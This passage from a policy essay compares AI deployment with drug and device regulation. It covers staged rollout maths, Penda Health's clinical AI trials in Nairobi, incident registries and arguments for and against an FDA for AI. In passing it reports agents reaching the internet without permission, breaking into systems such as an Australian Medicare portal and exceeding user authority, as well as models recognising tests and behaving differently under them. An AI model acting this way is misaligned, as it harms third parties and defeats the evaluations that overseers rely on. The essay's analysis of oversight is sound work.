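| Number of users | A few dozen staff | Anyone with an account |
| Permissions | Suggests an action for a person to approve | Acts alone, even when nobody can undo the result |
| Tools | No network connection | The internet, code and other people's systems |
| Unsupervised work | One answer at a time | Days of work between human checks |

The number of users mainly affects how many people a fault will hurt, while permissions and tools affect how badly it can hurt each of them. So it makes sense to widen use while permissions are limited, then expand them for a small group. Utah's pilot partly followed this approach by having doctors approve every renewal at first, but its second phase removes that check for every drug on the list at once. The state could have let the software renew hay fever tablets without a doctor's approval for a few months before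 allowing the same for anticoagulants.

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) reviews software that identifies the structures around the gallbladder during keyhole surgery. It similarly recommends stronger evidence the closer the software's output comes to an irreversible act, such as cutting a duct. Developers would first test a frozen version on data from other hospitals, then run it silently during real operations, and only then let a few surgeons see its output. The review also warns that accurate labelling doesn't prove the software will reduce bile duct injuries, which are so rare that only large studies could show a difference.

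The longer an agent works unsupervised, the more likely it is to go beyond what the user allowed, even if it behaves the same way at every step. If each step has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of overstepping, the chance of overstepping at least once is 1% in a 10-step task and 39% in a 500-step task. Real agents may do worse on long tasks, because one failed step can lead to a riskier one, as happened in OpenAI's July tests.

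Those tests also showed that a system may get a different dose from the one its developer intended, since the agents reached the internet without permission. The Rennes trial had a similar problem, which only blood tests could reveal. The AI equivalent of a blood test is a log of what the agent reached and did, and someone has to check that log before raising any of the four doses.

The wait between steps also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice harm. OpenAI's alarm in July went off eight days into the break-in. If a developer with an alarm that slow expanded a deployment every week, it would always be acting on incomplete results.

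### How much more use does a clean record justify?

Under Europe's drug-trial guideline, companies choose and justify the size of each dose increase. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, offer a formula for the size of the next stage. They developed it for self-driving vehicles but say it could apply to the early deployment of any system.

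*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) already described this staged approach for aircraft. A type of airliner may make 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime, while test pilots might make only 1,000 before regulators certify it. No test programme can provide enough evidence for the whole lifetime, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass safely, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

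Bishop and colleagues start with *P*, the probability, judged before launch, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The system then operates for a while without one. How likely is it to stay free of mishaps for *k* times as much use again? Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first period cleanly. The answer is then

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

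Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. The worst case is a moderately frequent fault, because a very frequent one would probably have shown up in the record already, and one that occurs once in a billion tasks probably won't occur in the next stage either.

Suppose a developer is 80% confident that an AI agent has no fault that would make it destroy a customer's records. The agent completes 1,000 tasks without doing so, and the developer wants to allow 3,000 more. With *P* = 0.8 and *k* = 3, the worst value of *x* is about 0.61, which means a faulty agent has a 61% chance of getting through the first 1,000 tasks without destroying records. Among 100 such agents, 80 sound and 20 faulty, about 12 of the faulty ones would get through, leaving 92 agents with clean records. About 9 of those 12 would destroy records in the next 3,000 tasks. In this worst case,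 the chance that an agent with a clean record destroys records is 9 in 92, or about 10%.

If a 10% risk is acceptable, the developer can go ahead. By the same calculation, the developer can run 12,000 more tasks after 4,000 without a failure, and then another 48,000. After five expansions without a failure, the total passes a million. In Bishop and colleagues' example, a company runs one test vehicle for a month, then three, then nine. If nothing goes wrong, it has 13 vehicle-months of experience, enough to justify another 39, or just over four months with nine vehicles.

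The table, taken from their results, gives the confidence a developer needs before launch for different sizes of the next stage.

| Next stage, compared with all clean use so far | Needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | Needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 26% | 50% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% |
| 3 times as much | 80% | 90% |
| 10 times as much | 86% | 93% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% |

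The last row is the most relevant to frontier models. To be 90% confident about a stage 100 times larger than the record, a developer must have been 89% confident before starting, so the clean record adds almost nothing to its confidence. A company that tests a model on a few thousand queries and then serves a billion a day relies almost entirely on what it believed before testing.

The method measures use rather than time, which matters when customers arrive quickly. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day for 30 days without a mishap. In the example above, that record justifies another 90,000 tasks. If the developer then opens the agent to the public and it handles a million tasks a day, the agent will use up those 90,000 tasks in just over two hours.

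The first stage is a weak point because the developer in the example has no record yet and can promise only an 80% chance of no mishap. Keeping that stage small limits the damage but doesn't make the system less likely to be faulty. The developer also has to justify the 80%. For simple software, engineers may be able to do that by checking the code thoroughly. Bishop and colleagues don't expect that to be possible for a self-driving car on public roads, and the figure would be even harder to defend for a frontier model.

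One suggested substitute is confidence that mishaps are very rare. If the developer is 80% sure that the agent destroys records in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks, the formula works nearly as well for the first 100,000 tasks, because a rate that low adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk. Beyond that, the developer needs new evidence from other sources, such as simulations.

The formula also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. A single mishap removes all the confidence built up so far, which Bishop and colleagues think is reasonable in early use, when even one serious accident would be alarming. They consider the method well suited to a driverless truck in a mine, but suited to driverless cars on public roads only in the early period. Utah's renewal software is closer to the truck because it has one task and a fixed list of drugs, while a general-purpose model is closer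 to the car and also faces users who deliberately look for faults.

Even if the table's exact numbers are unreliable, developers can use it to avoid expanding too quickly. Expanding threefold after a stage without problems can be reasonable, but if developers expand a hundredfold, they miss most of what they could learn from a staged release.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Neither Utah's pilot nor OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol had a comparison group. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, showed that an AI deployment can have one. Most of its patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training followed by a supervised year. Penda's AI Consult software sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

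*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced an AI decision support tool. Staff audited 100 random cases from an early version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave an improved version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. The first month was an induction period in which officers got used to the tool and Penda fixed problems such as slow responses. The main comparison began on 1 March.

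For the other officers, the software ran in shadow mode, analysing their notes and recording warnings without displaying them. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits. The table shows approximate error rates in the main period, calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Relative reduction |
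|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

In the first month, the induction period, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the assistant, which could easily have been chance. Officers were ignoring many of the warnings. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. After Penda coached the officers who had the tool, their figure fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. As with keyhole surgery, an early comparison would partly have measured the officers' inexperience with the tool.

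But patients in the induction period still bear the risk. An infant died during that month after the software had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red warnings were not reliably visible at the time, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had recorded several red warnings without displaying them. Withholding the warnings was still defensible, because nobody yet knew whether they did more good than harm.

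The error rates may overstate the assistant's benefit, because doctors judged notes rather than patients, and the assistant prompts officers to write fuller notes, which may earn better marks even if the care is the same. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the assistant group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

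*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested how the assistant affected patients' outcomes. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and advice for the software but had no role in the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the assistant, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

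Both results can be right. The assistant improved the notes in the trial too, and many errors in a patient's notes probably don't affect whether the patient recovers within two weeks. But the earlier study had projected 29,000 fewer visits with treatment errors each year at Penda alone. Without the later trial, people could easily have assumed a similarly large benefit to patients.

The trial's reviewers also judged 1,000 of the assistant's red warnings, and rated 11 as unsafe and another 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If unsafe advice occurred at a rate of 1.1%, the 99 cases in Penda's first audit would have had a one-in-three chance of including none. The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Independent academics estimated that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

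Software can easily assign users to groups at random. It can also run in shadow mode, silently processing real cases, which is impossible with surgery. Utah could have given half of its eligible patients, chosen at random, ordinary prescription renewals and compared how many in each group ran out of pills, missed check-ups or went to hospital. Comparing users would reveal much less about hacking, since the victims are usually outside both groups.

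Several researchers have tried to turn such methods into a standard path. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, adapted the phases of drug trials to health software. You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment*, propose four phases for hospitals:

1. Safety: could the software harm patients?
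2. Efficacy: can it do the job at all?
3. Effectiveness: does it do the job in ordinary care, and how does it compare with the existing standard?
4. Monitoring: does it keep working after the hospital has adopted it?

Penda's evaluation roughly fits this scheme. The audit addressed safety, the randomised rollout compared the assistant with ordinary care, and staff kept reviewing reports of harm. Utah's pilot covers safety and includes some monitoring, but none of its three phases includes a comparison with existing practice. Such a comparison would test the state's claim that ordinary renewals are often hasty too.

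### Who decides whether to stop

The Kenyan trial had a data and safety monitoring board, which examines results while a trial is still running. The board was independent of the researchers and had no financial interest in the assistant's success. Staff had to tell the board about any death or other serious event within 48 hours of learning of it. The board conducted an early review after the first 1,000 patients had enrolled, and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

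The company that builds an AI model usually also chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether the model has passed. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such a company can reject its own model. But self-review is least convincing in close cases, such as the release of GPT-6.2 Astra with its mixed results, and commercial pressure matters most in those cases.

Setting a pass mark in advance leaves less room for wishful thinking. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, proposes that clinicians and developers agree on numerical thresholds for each stage of a health product, based on the risk of its particular use. Such thresholds would be a clear improvement on Utah's "consistent safety", but the company would still be judging its own product unless someone independent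 enforced them.

A board that meets every few weeks is too slow to stop an AI agent. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is much better suited to how quickly an agent can cause harm. A sensible arrangement would let the company's staff or software stop the system immediately and have outsiders decide when to restart it. Under that arrangement, an outside board would have seen the new evidence of alignment before OpenAI resumed its large training run in August.

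The board would need access to confidential logs and would have to include members who understand them, and each restart would take longer. The board would not be perfectly independent. The organisation running a medical trial often appoints and pays its board, and the Kenyan board could only recommend a halt. But the company would at least have to explain why if it went ahead against the board's advice.

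### Incident reports without a denominator

A medical registry records every artificial hip or heart valve implanted, including those that work. AI has no public equivalent. Governments and companies are mainly building lists of things that went wrong.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, as deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models deceiving their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, so an agent that broke into a database and hurt nobody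 might not qualify.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. This definition is broader than California's, but both require harm to have already happened.

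*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the logic behind the Californian law. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, including how much the model was in use.

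OpenAI has published more than these laws' definitions would seem to require. By 16 October 2026, it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Nobody can turn that count into a rate without the total number of agent tasks. The dates are also hard to interpret, because the agents may have behaved worse in those two months, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly after the July break-in. A rival that published nothing would look safer than OpenAI, much as a less widely used hip implant can look safer than it is because it draws fewer complaints.

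Disclosure can also be slow. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements seem fair. A registry should collect reports of minor breaches as early warnings, and the portal's operators could have used those three months to look for other intrusions. Reports under the Californian and European laws normally go to officials in those jurisdictions, so an Australian agency would still depend on the developer to tell it.

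When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer has the denominator (the total number of uses). It can count every task and record the model's version, the tools it used and how long it worked alone. OpenAI could publish totals for each of these without revealing anything about its customers. Nobody has the denominator for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can count downloads but not uses.

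Even complete logs may not show what happened after an AI system acted. A developer can see that its model recommended a drug, but only the patient's hospital sees the side effect. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that dividing information between organisations may limit monitoring, and that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough. An AI registry would need to match outcomes to products, as hip registries do. One way would be to label every action with the model, its version and the company running it. Part of this information is already available to pharmacists in Utah, who can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

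A useful first registry could be small, covering only agents that act without approval in a few settings, such as health records and payment systems. It could require every developer to report total tasks, near misses and harms each month. Compulsory reporting would matter more than detail, because developers could leave out their worst months if reporting were voluntary. Governments and large companies could enforce it by buying AI services only from developers that report, much as the American Medicare programme used payment to enforce reporting on heart valves.

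### When an older model's record counts

Developers usually replace AI models well before anyone has completed a long study of them. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 version of GPT-4o and published the results in 2026, when much newer models were available. They describe their findings as a benchmark for that time, since performance depends on the version. Penda designed its software so that it could easily switch to another model, but switching changes the part of the system that gives the advice.

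Bishop and colleagues note that if a developer can convincingly show that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, it can count the old version's clean record toward the new one, and any error will be on the cautious side. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), later work has extended these methods to vehicles that change over time.

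Evidence from an earlier setting helps only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new and somewhat easier setting. Engineers start out 80% confident that it is safe enough, and 90% confident that it will do no worse in the new setting than in the old one. After 200 clean runs in the new setting, their confidence in its safety rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting brings it to 89.9%, but still more old runs would add very little because they can't remove the doubt about whether the two settings are comparable.

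A small doubt can also outweigh an excellent record. Strigini (2025) gives a simple calculation. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million uses, but concede that if they are wrong it might fail once in 100. The overall chance of failure is

0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the 10% doubt, so lowering the claimed failure rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion would make no visible difference. A fallback claim that holds even if the main one is wrong would help far more. If separate safeguards kept the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 even then, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. For an AI agent, the fallback might be a monitor that does not depend on the agent's good behaviour, or a limit on how many records the agent can change in an hour.

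For a predecessor's record to support a new model, the new model should do the same kind of task, with the same permissions and for similar users. The developer should also run both models on the same cases, because newer models are not reliably safer. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority, and a developer that trusted each successor would have released it.

The old model's record is very weak evidence about harm that the model was unable to cause. In testing, Astra completed a browser attack and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so a long history without such attacks by Sol would be almost no evidence about Astra. In such a case the new model is like the first drug to act on a new target, and the developer has to start again with the equivalent of a low dose.

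Most real cases fall in between. If Utah let Doctronic renew injectable diabetes drugs, as one of the company's founders hopes, the software's record with tablets would be evidence that the identity checks and the search of past prescriptions work, since those would stay the same. It would be much weaker evidence that the software asks the right questions about injections. For those drugs, doctors should go back to approving every renewal first.

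## Where the comparison with medicine fails

Doctors can go back to approving every renewal only if somebody notices that the software has started doing something new. With drugs this is usually obvious, because a different molecule counts as a different drug. AI products can change without their owners realising it, and they differ from drugs and operations in other ways that limit what a staged evaluation can show. Most of these differences can be at least partly addressed, and much of the dispute over whether AI needs its own FDA stems from them.

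### A product that keeps changing

Many companies build products on a model that another company owns and updates. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, explains how such a product can start behaving differently even though its own code hasn't changed. The model's developer may release a new version, someone may edit the standing instructions sent with each question, or the documents the product searches may change. A product that passed its tests could therefore fail the same tests a few months later.

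Regulators also have to decide when a modified AI model counts as a new product, and the answer is unclear. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software, and either step can make it more dangerous. These modifications are a problem for registries too. Australian analysts could pool thousands of patients because they had all received the same hip implant, but a harm rate pooled from hundreds of modified versions of a model might not describe any of them well.

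Medicine has some experience with products that change. The FDA lets makers of AI-based medical devices include in their application a plan that lists the changes they expect to make and the tests each change must pass. They can then make those changes without applying again. In 2025 Rosenthal and colleagues proposed "dynamic deployment", in which a clinical trial governs a medical AI system's updates instead of testing one frozen version. Under either arrangement, Doctronic would have to pass agreed tests before it tuned its software to approve more renewals.

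A change plan works well for a product with one function, but it covers only the changes that someone foresaw. People often want a new frontier model because it can do things the last one couldn't. No plan written for GPT-5.6 Sol could have listed the tests needed for Astra's new hacking abilities.

### One flaw can reach everyone

The rule of three assumes that exposures are independent. Patients' bodies differ, so doctors can infer fairly little about one patient's reaction to an established drug from another's. But a single model answers every user, and if it fails on a question once, it will probably fail on that question again.

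Suppose a developer asks a model 3,000 test questions, 100 each of 30 kinds, and gets no harmful answers. If the answers are independent, the ceiling on the rate of harm is 0.1%. If questions of the same kind tend to pass or fail together, the test is worth less. Let *ρ* be the correlation between questions of one kind, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all pass or all fail). By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 3,000 questions are worth about

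3,000 / (1 + 99*ρ*)

independent ones.

| Correlation *ρ* | Independent questions the test is worth | Highest rate of harm still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Asking more questions of the same kinds adds little information. If results on questions of the same kind have a correlation of 0.5, asking ten times as many makes the test equivalent to 60 independent questions instead of 59. Adding 30 new kinds, with 100 questions each, would double the original 59.

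Attackers make the problem much worse, because someone who finds a working attack can use it against every copy of the model or publish it. Suppose a model serves 10 million people a day and harms nobody for 100 days. If each person's use on each day is an independent exposure, the record is a billion exposures without harm. That puts a ceiling of 3 in a billion on the risk per exposure, or about one person harmed a month. But if the danger is a single attack that would harm everyone who uses the model that day, the record is only 100 days without harm. The ceiling is then a 3% chance each day of harming 10 million people. That averages 300,000 people a day, ten million times the first ceiling. Even this is optimistic, because attackers keep learning and later days may be riskier.

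Drugs can cause correlated harm too. TGN1412 injured all six men who received it, and a contaminated batch of any drug can hurt everyone who takes it. But correlation also makes sentinel dosing work and means one repair can protect every user. Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak for everyone with one new classifier, whereas each surgeon had to learn separately how to avoid cutting the bile duct.

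This reply is convincing when the developer finds the flaw first and runs the model on its own servers. It also gives developers reason to count the kinds of task and attack they have tried, rather than the number of queries, and to release each update to a small share of users first. A gradual release limits the damage from a flaw the update introduces, but not from an attack that also works on the old version.

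### A product that may recognise the test

Unlike a drug, an AI model can detect clues that it is being tested, such as made-up names or a task no customer would set, and may act differently because of them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than the model before it. Carpenter and Ezell mention the related worry that training may teach a model to behave well in tests without teaching it to behave well elsewhere.

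Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but it recognised 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Only the other 300 results are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence of how it behaves at other times. The developer usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognised.

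People in drug trials also act differently when they know what they are taking, so researchers hide who has received the placebo. A developer can do something similar by drawing tests from real tasks, or by running the model silently on live cases. A closer parallel is Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI would be checking a random sample of real work after release.

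Such checks come after exposure has begun, so they support a small first stage but can't replace the tests before it. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test. Carpenter and Ezell said it was an open question whether such methods would give useful results on large models. Until they do, a clean test record should probably count for less when a model is better at spotting tests.

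### Harm to people who never agreed

Volunteers in drug trials sign a consent form, but people affected by an AI system may not know it is being used. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, notes that the people who use an AI system are often not the ones it affects most. Employers, police forces, banks and hospitals use AI on people with less power, who may also have no way to seek redress.

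A bank knows whose loan its software refused, so it can tell the applicant and offer an appeal to a human reviewer. Nobody can offer this to the victims of a future cyberattack, because nobody knows who they will be.

The rules for animal viruses help somewhat with both groups because they combine counselling for close contacts with public discussion and strict control at the source. Control at the source carries over best. A sealed test environment has much the same purpose as a closed herd of pigs, and OpenAI's July tests showed what happens when the seal fails. Monitoring carries over less well. Doctors know which patients received a pig organ and can test them for decades, but the victim of an attack may never learn whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one. Attackers also misuse models deliberately, whereas no one is trying to help a pig virus spread.

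Societies accept some risks to people who never consented, such as the risk of a plane crashing into a house. They rely on safety law, insurance and compensation because individual consent is impossible. The same approach seems the best available for AI, but it requires someone other than the seller to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Releases that nobody can recall

DePuy could stop selling its hip implant, and surgeons could remove many of those already implanted. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't stop others from distributing them or recall the copies people already have. Some medical treatments are also irreversible, such as KJ Muldoon's gene edit, but that edit stays in one child, while anyone with a copy of a model can make more copies.

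Even an unreleased model can be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it and use it for something else. A cancelled model is still a file that a thief could copy and run, so a developer that cancels one for safety reasons has to keep guarding it or delete it.

The natural precaution is for a developer to offer the model through its own servers first, where it can still cut off access, and to publish the parameters only after a long clean record. But that record would not cover what people do once they have the parameters, such as retraining the model to remove its refusals. Testers have to try those modifications before the parameters are published, as researchers did when they trained GPT-2 on extremist writing.

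American policy may be heading the other way. In August 2026 the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption is reasonable if cheap models are also weak. But the price of a given ability keeps falling, which makes cost a poor guide to danger, and a mistaken release of an open model can't be undone. An exemption based on measured abilities would be safer.

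### Trials that outlast the model

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing, contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with AI models that "often come and go in just 10-15 months". The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the drug figure starts with laboratory discovery and the AI figure describes how long a model lasts. But the short life of models is a real problem for evaluation, and the Kenyan trial of Penda's assistant encountered it.

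Studies of AI can be much quicker than drug trials. The main part of Penda's earlier comparison took only seven weeks, because its clinics were already seeing thousands of patients and Penda could switch the software on for half of the staff. A hospital could also keep a comparison group running permanently and swap in each new model, so it would not need a new trial for every release.

Another way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome people care about. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on such surrogate measures, for example whether a tumour shrinks. But improving a surrogate may not improve the outcome. Penda's assistant improved clinicians' notes but did not clearly improve their patients' recovery. And if a harm takes a year to appear, such as patients slowly giving up their check-ups, no study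 design can detect it sooner.

### No agreed measure of benefit

Regulators let doctors use some very toxic cancer drugs because they also prolong lives. The AI Now Institute argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether the systems work. A drug's maker has to show an effect on an agreed outcome, but companies that sell general-purpose AI rarely make claims specific enough to test. Opponents of licensing also want benefits counted, because they expect them to be huge, whereas the institute doubts that anyone has shown them.

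The FDA approves a drug for particular uses without judging its benefit to the world in general, and a regulator could treat AI the same way. Researchers can measure whether Penda's patients recover or whether Utah's patients run out of pills. These measurements don't show the benefit of a frontier model as a whole, but a hospital doesn't need to know that to decide whether to use the model for one task.

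American regulators began reviewing new drugs for safety before sale in the 1930s, but Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. So regulators can review safety without an agreed measure of benefit, at least when the danger is plain. Such a measure is hardest to do without when the same ability causes both the benefit and the harm, as with an AI's ability to find software flaws.

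### What approval regulation requires

Under approval regulation, the law bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has accepted tests of it. Carpenter and Ezell stress that approval regulation needs both the tests and the regulator's power to veto the product. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a rich one wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

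That system works for drugs because several conditions hold. The table sets out how well frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product | A registered molecule | A model that developers and customers keep altering |
| Known companies | A sponsor answers for each drug | A few large developers, but many firms that modify or deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | Some harms that nobody has yet seen, and tests that may mislead |
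| Visible testing | Trials involve hospitals and registration | Developers can test in private |
| Visible development | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell openly | Large training runs use conspicuous amounts of computing power, but modifications may not |

Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles the most serious: the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic harm, and the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development. Imagining bad scenarios is not enough. Regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Enforcement takes many people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI had no comparable workforce. Even the FDA struggles to get promised studies finished. Within five years, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they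 had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation. Training a frontier model is so expensive that regulators may have only a few companies to watch, and the owners of large data centres could report big training runs. Regulators could learn what to measure from lighter rules, such as compulsory reporting. American drug law developed this way, starting in 1906 with a power to remove products already on the market. Countries also do not always compete to have the weakest rules. Europe, for example, moved towards America's stricter drug standards over time.

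The weakness of this gradual approach is that the worst harm may come before anyone has learned how to prevent it. Drug regulators learned from disasters that killed many people but ended once sales stopped. A disaster that spread from a published AI model might continue even after the developer withdrew the model.

Approval at the point of sale would have missed the model that did most of the damage in OpenAI's July tests, because it was a research model that the company never meant to sell. Regulators could instead copy aircraft certification and start the approval process before training. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission, based on its security measures and its forecast of the model's capabilities. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. The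 regulator would then set the conditions for release.

This scheme deals with theft and with danger during development much better than a gate at release would. But it depends on computing power being a good guide to danger, and that may change as developers learn to do more with less. Aircraft engineers also know a great deal about how planes fail, whereas the list of requirements for a new model could omit a crucial one.

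### The case for making developers prove safety

In *An FDA for AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who had studied the FDA for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Stein recommended studying a model closely before release, much as in a clinical trial, and reporting problems afterwards. Dunlop thought AI regulation could usefully copy the FDA's burden of proof. A drug company has to convince the FDA that its product is safe and effective, whereas a government institute with early access to an AI model has to find the dangers itself. Dunlop also favoured releasing models more slowly, with early access for researchers, because a wide release is very hard to reverse.

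Their case depends mainly on third-party harm and on releases that nobody can recall. If a bad model could hurt only willing users and could always be withdrawn, the usual practice of releasing first and fixing later would be much easier to defend. The possibility that models recognise tests weakens their case, because a developer can't prove a model safe with tests that nobody trusts. The regulator might then have to refuse everything or accept weak evidence. Stein conceded that the FDA's approach suits risks that trials can reveal, and that an agency working closely with an industry may lose some independence.

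The AI Now Institute credits the FDA with forcing companies to produce knowledge about their drugs, much of which the agency then publishes. It also notes that doctors and insurers provide a second check when the agency is too lenient. Few uses of AI have such a check. Pharmacists in Utah can question a prescription renewed by AI, but most people use chatbots without a professional reviewing the output. An approval for AI would therefore have to be stricter than a drug approval to give the same protection.

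In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He said that convincing the FDA takes a great deal of work and roughly a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement (凤凰网, 2026, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). Hinton does not want to stop AI development and considers its value to science, medicine and education too great to give up (虎嗅网, 2026, *Hinton最新访谈*).

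Hinton considers the problem urgent because AI is progressing quickly. People are already using AI to improve AI, and he guessed that things might become much worse within a year or two. That is a strong reason to act soon, but copying the FDA could take too long, since the agency took most of a century to reach its present form. A narrower law covering a few companies and a few dangerous abilities would be easier to pass in time.

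### The case against an FDA for AI

The essay against licensing begins with beta blockers, a group of heart and blood-pressure drugs. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to these drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when an approved drug kills someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for one, so they tend to be too cautious. Delaying a frontier model could do even more damage, because the model might have helped in every part of the economy.

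This argument relies on two real concerns, that models succeed one another quickly and that nobody has measured their benefits. But the beta-blocker example also relies on a weak part of the comparison with medicine. The patients whom propranolol might have harmed were the same people who stood to gain from it, and they could have chosen to take the risk. The parallel is close for a tool like Penda's, where a long delay could well lead to deaths. It is weaker for a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, because the people at risk don't choose to take that risk.

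The essay also predicts that licensing would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long waits. Dunlop answered that the cost of training already favours large companies, and that Europe's medicines agency has an office to help smaller firms. The essay also objects that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech could be unconstitutional censorship. This objection seems stronger against controls on what a chatbot may write than against controls on an agent that can break into other people's computers.

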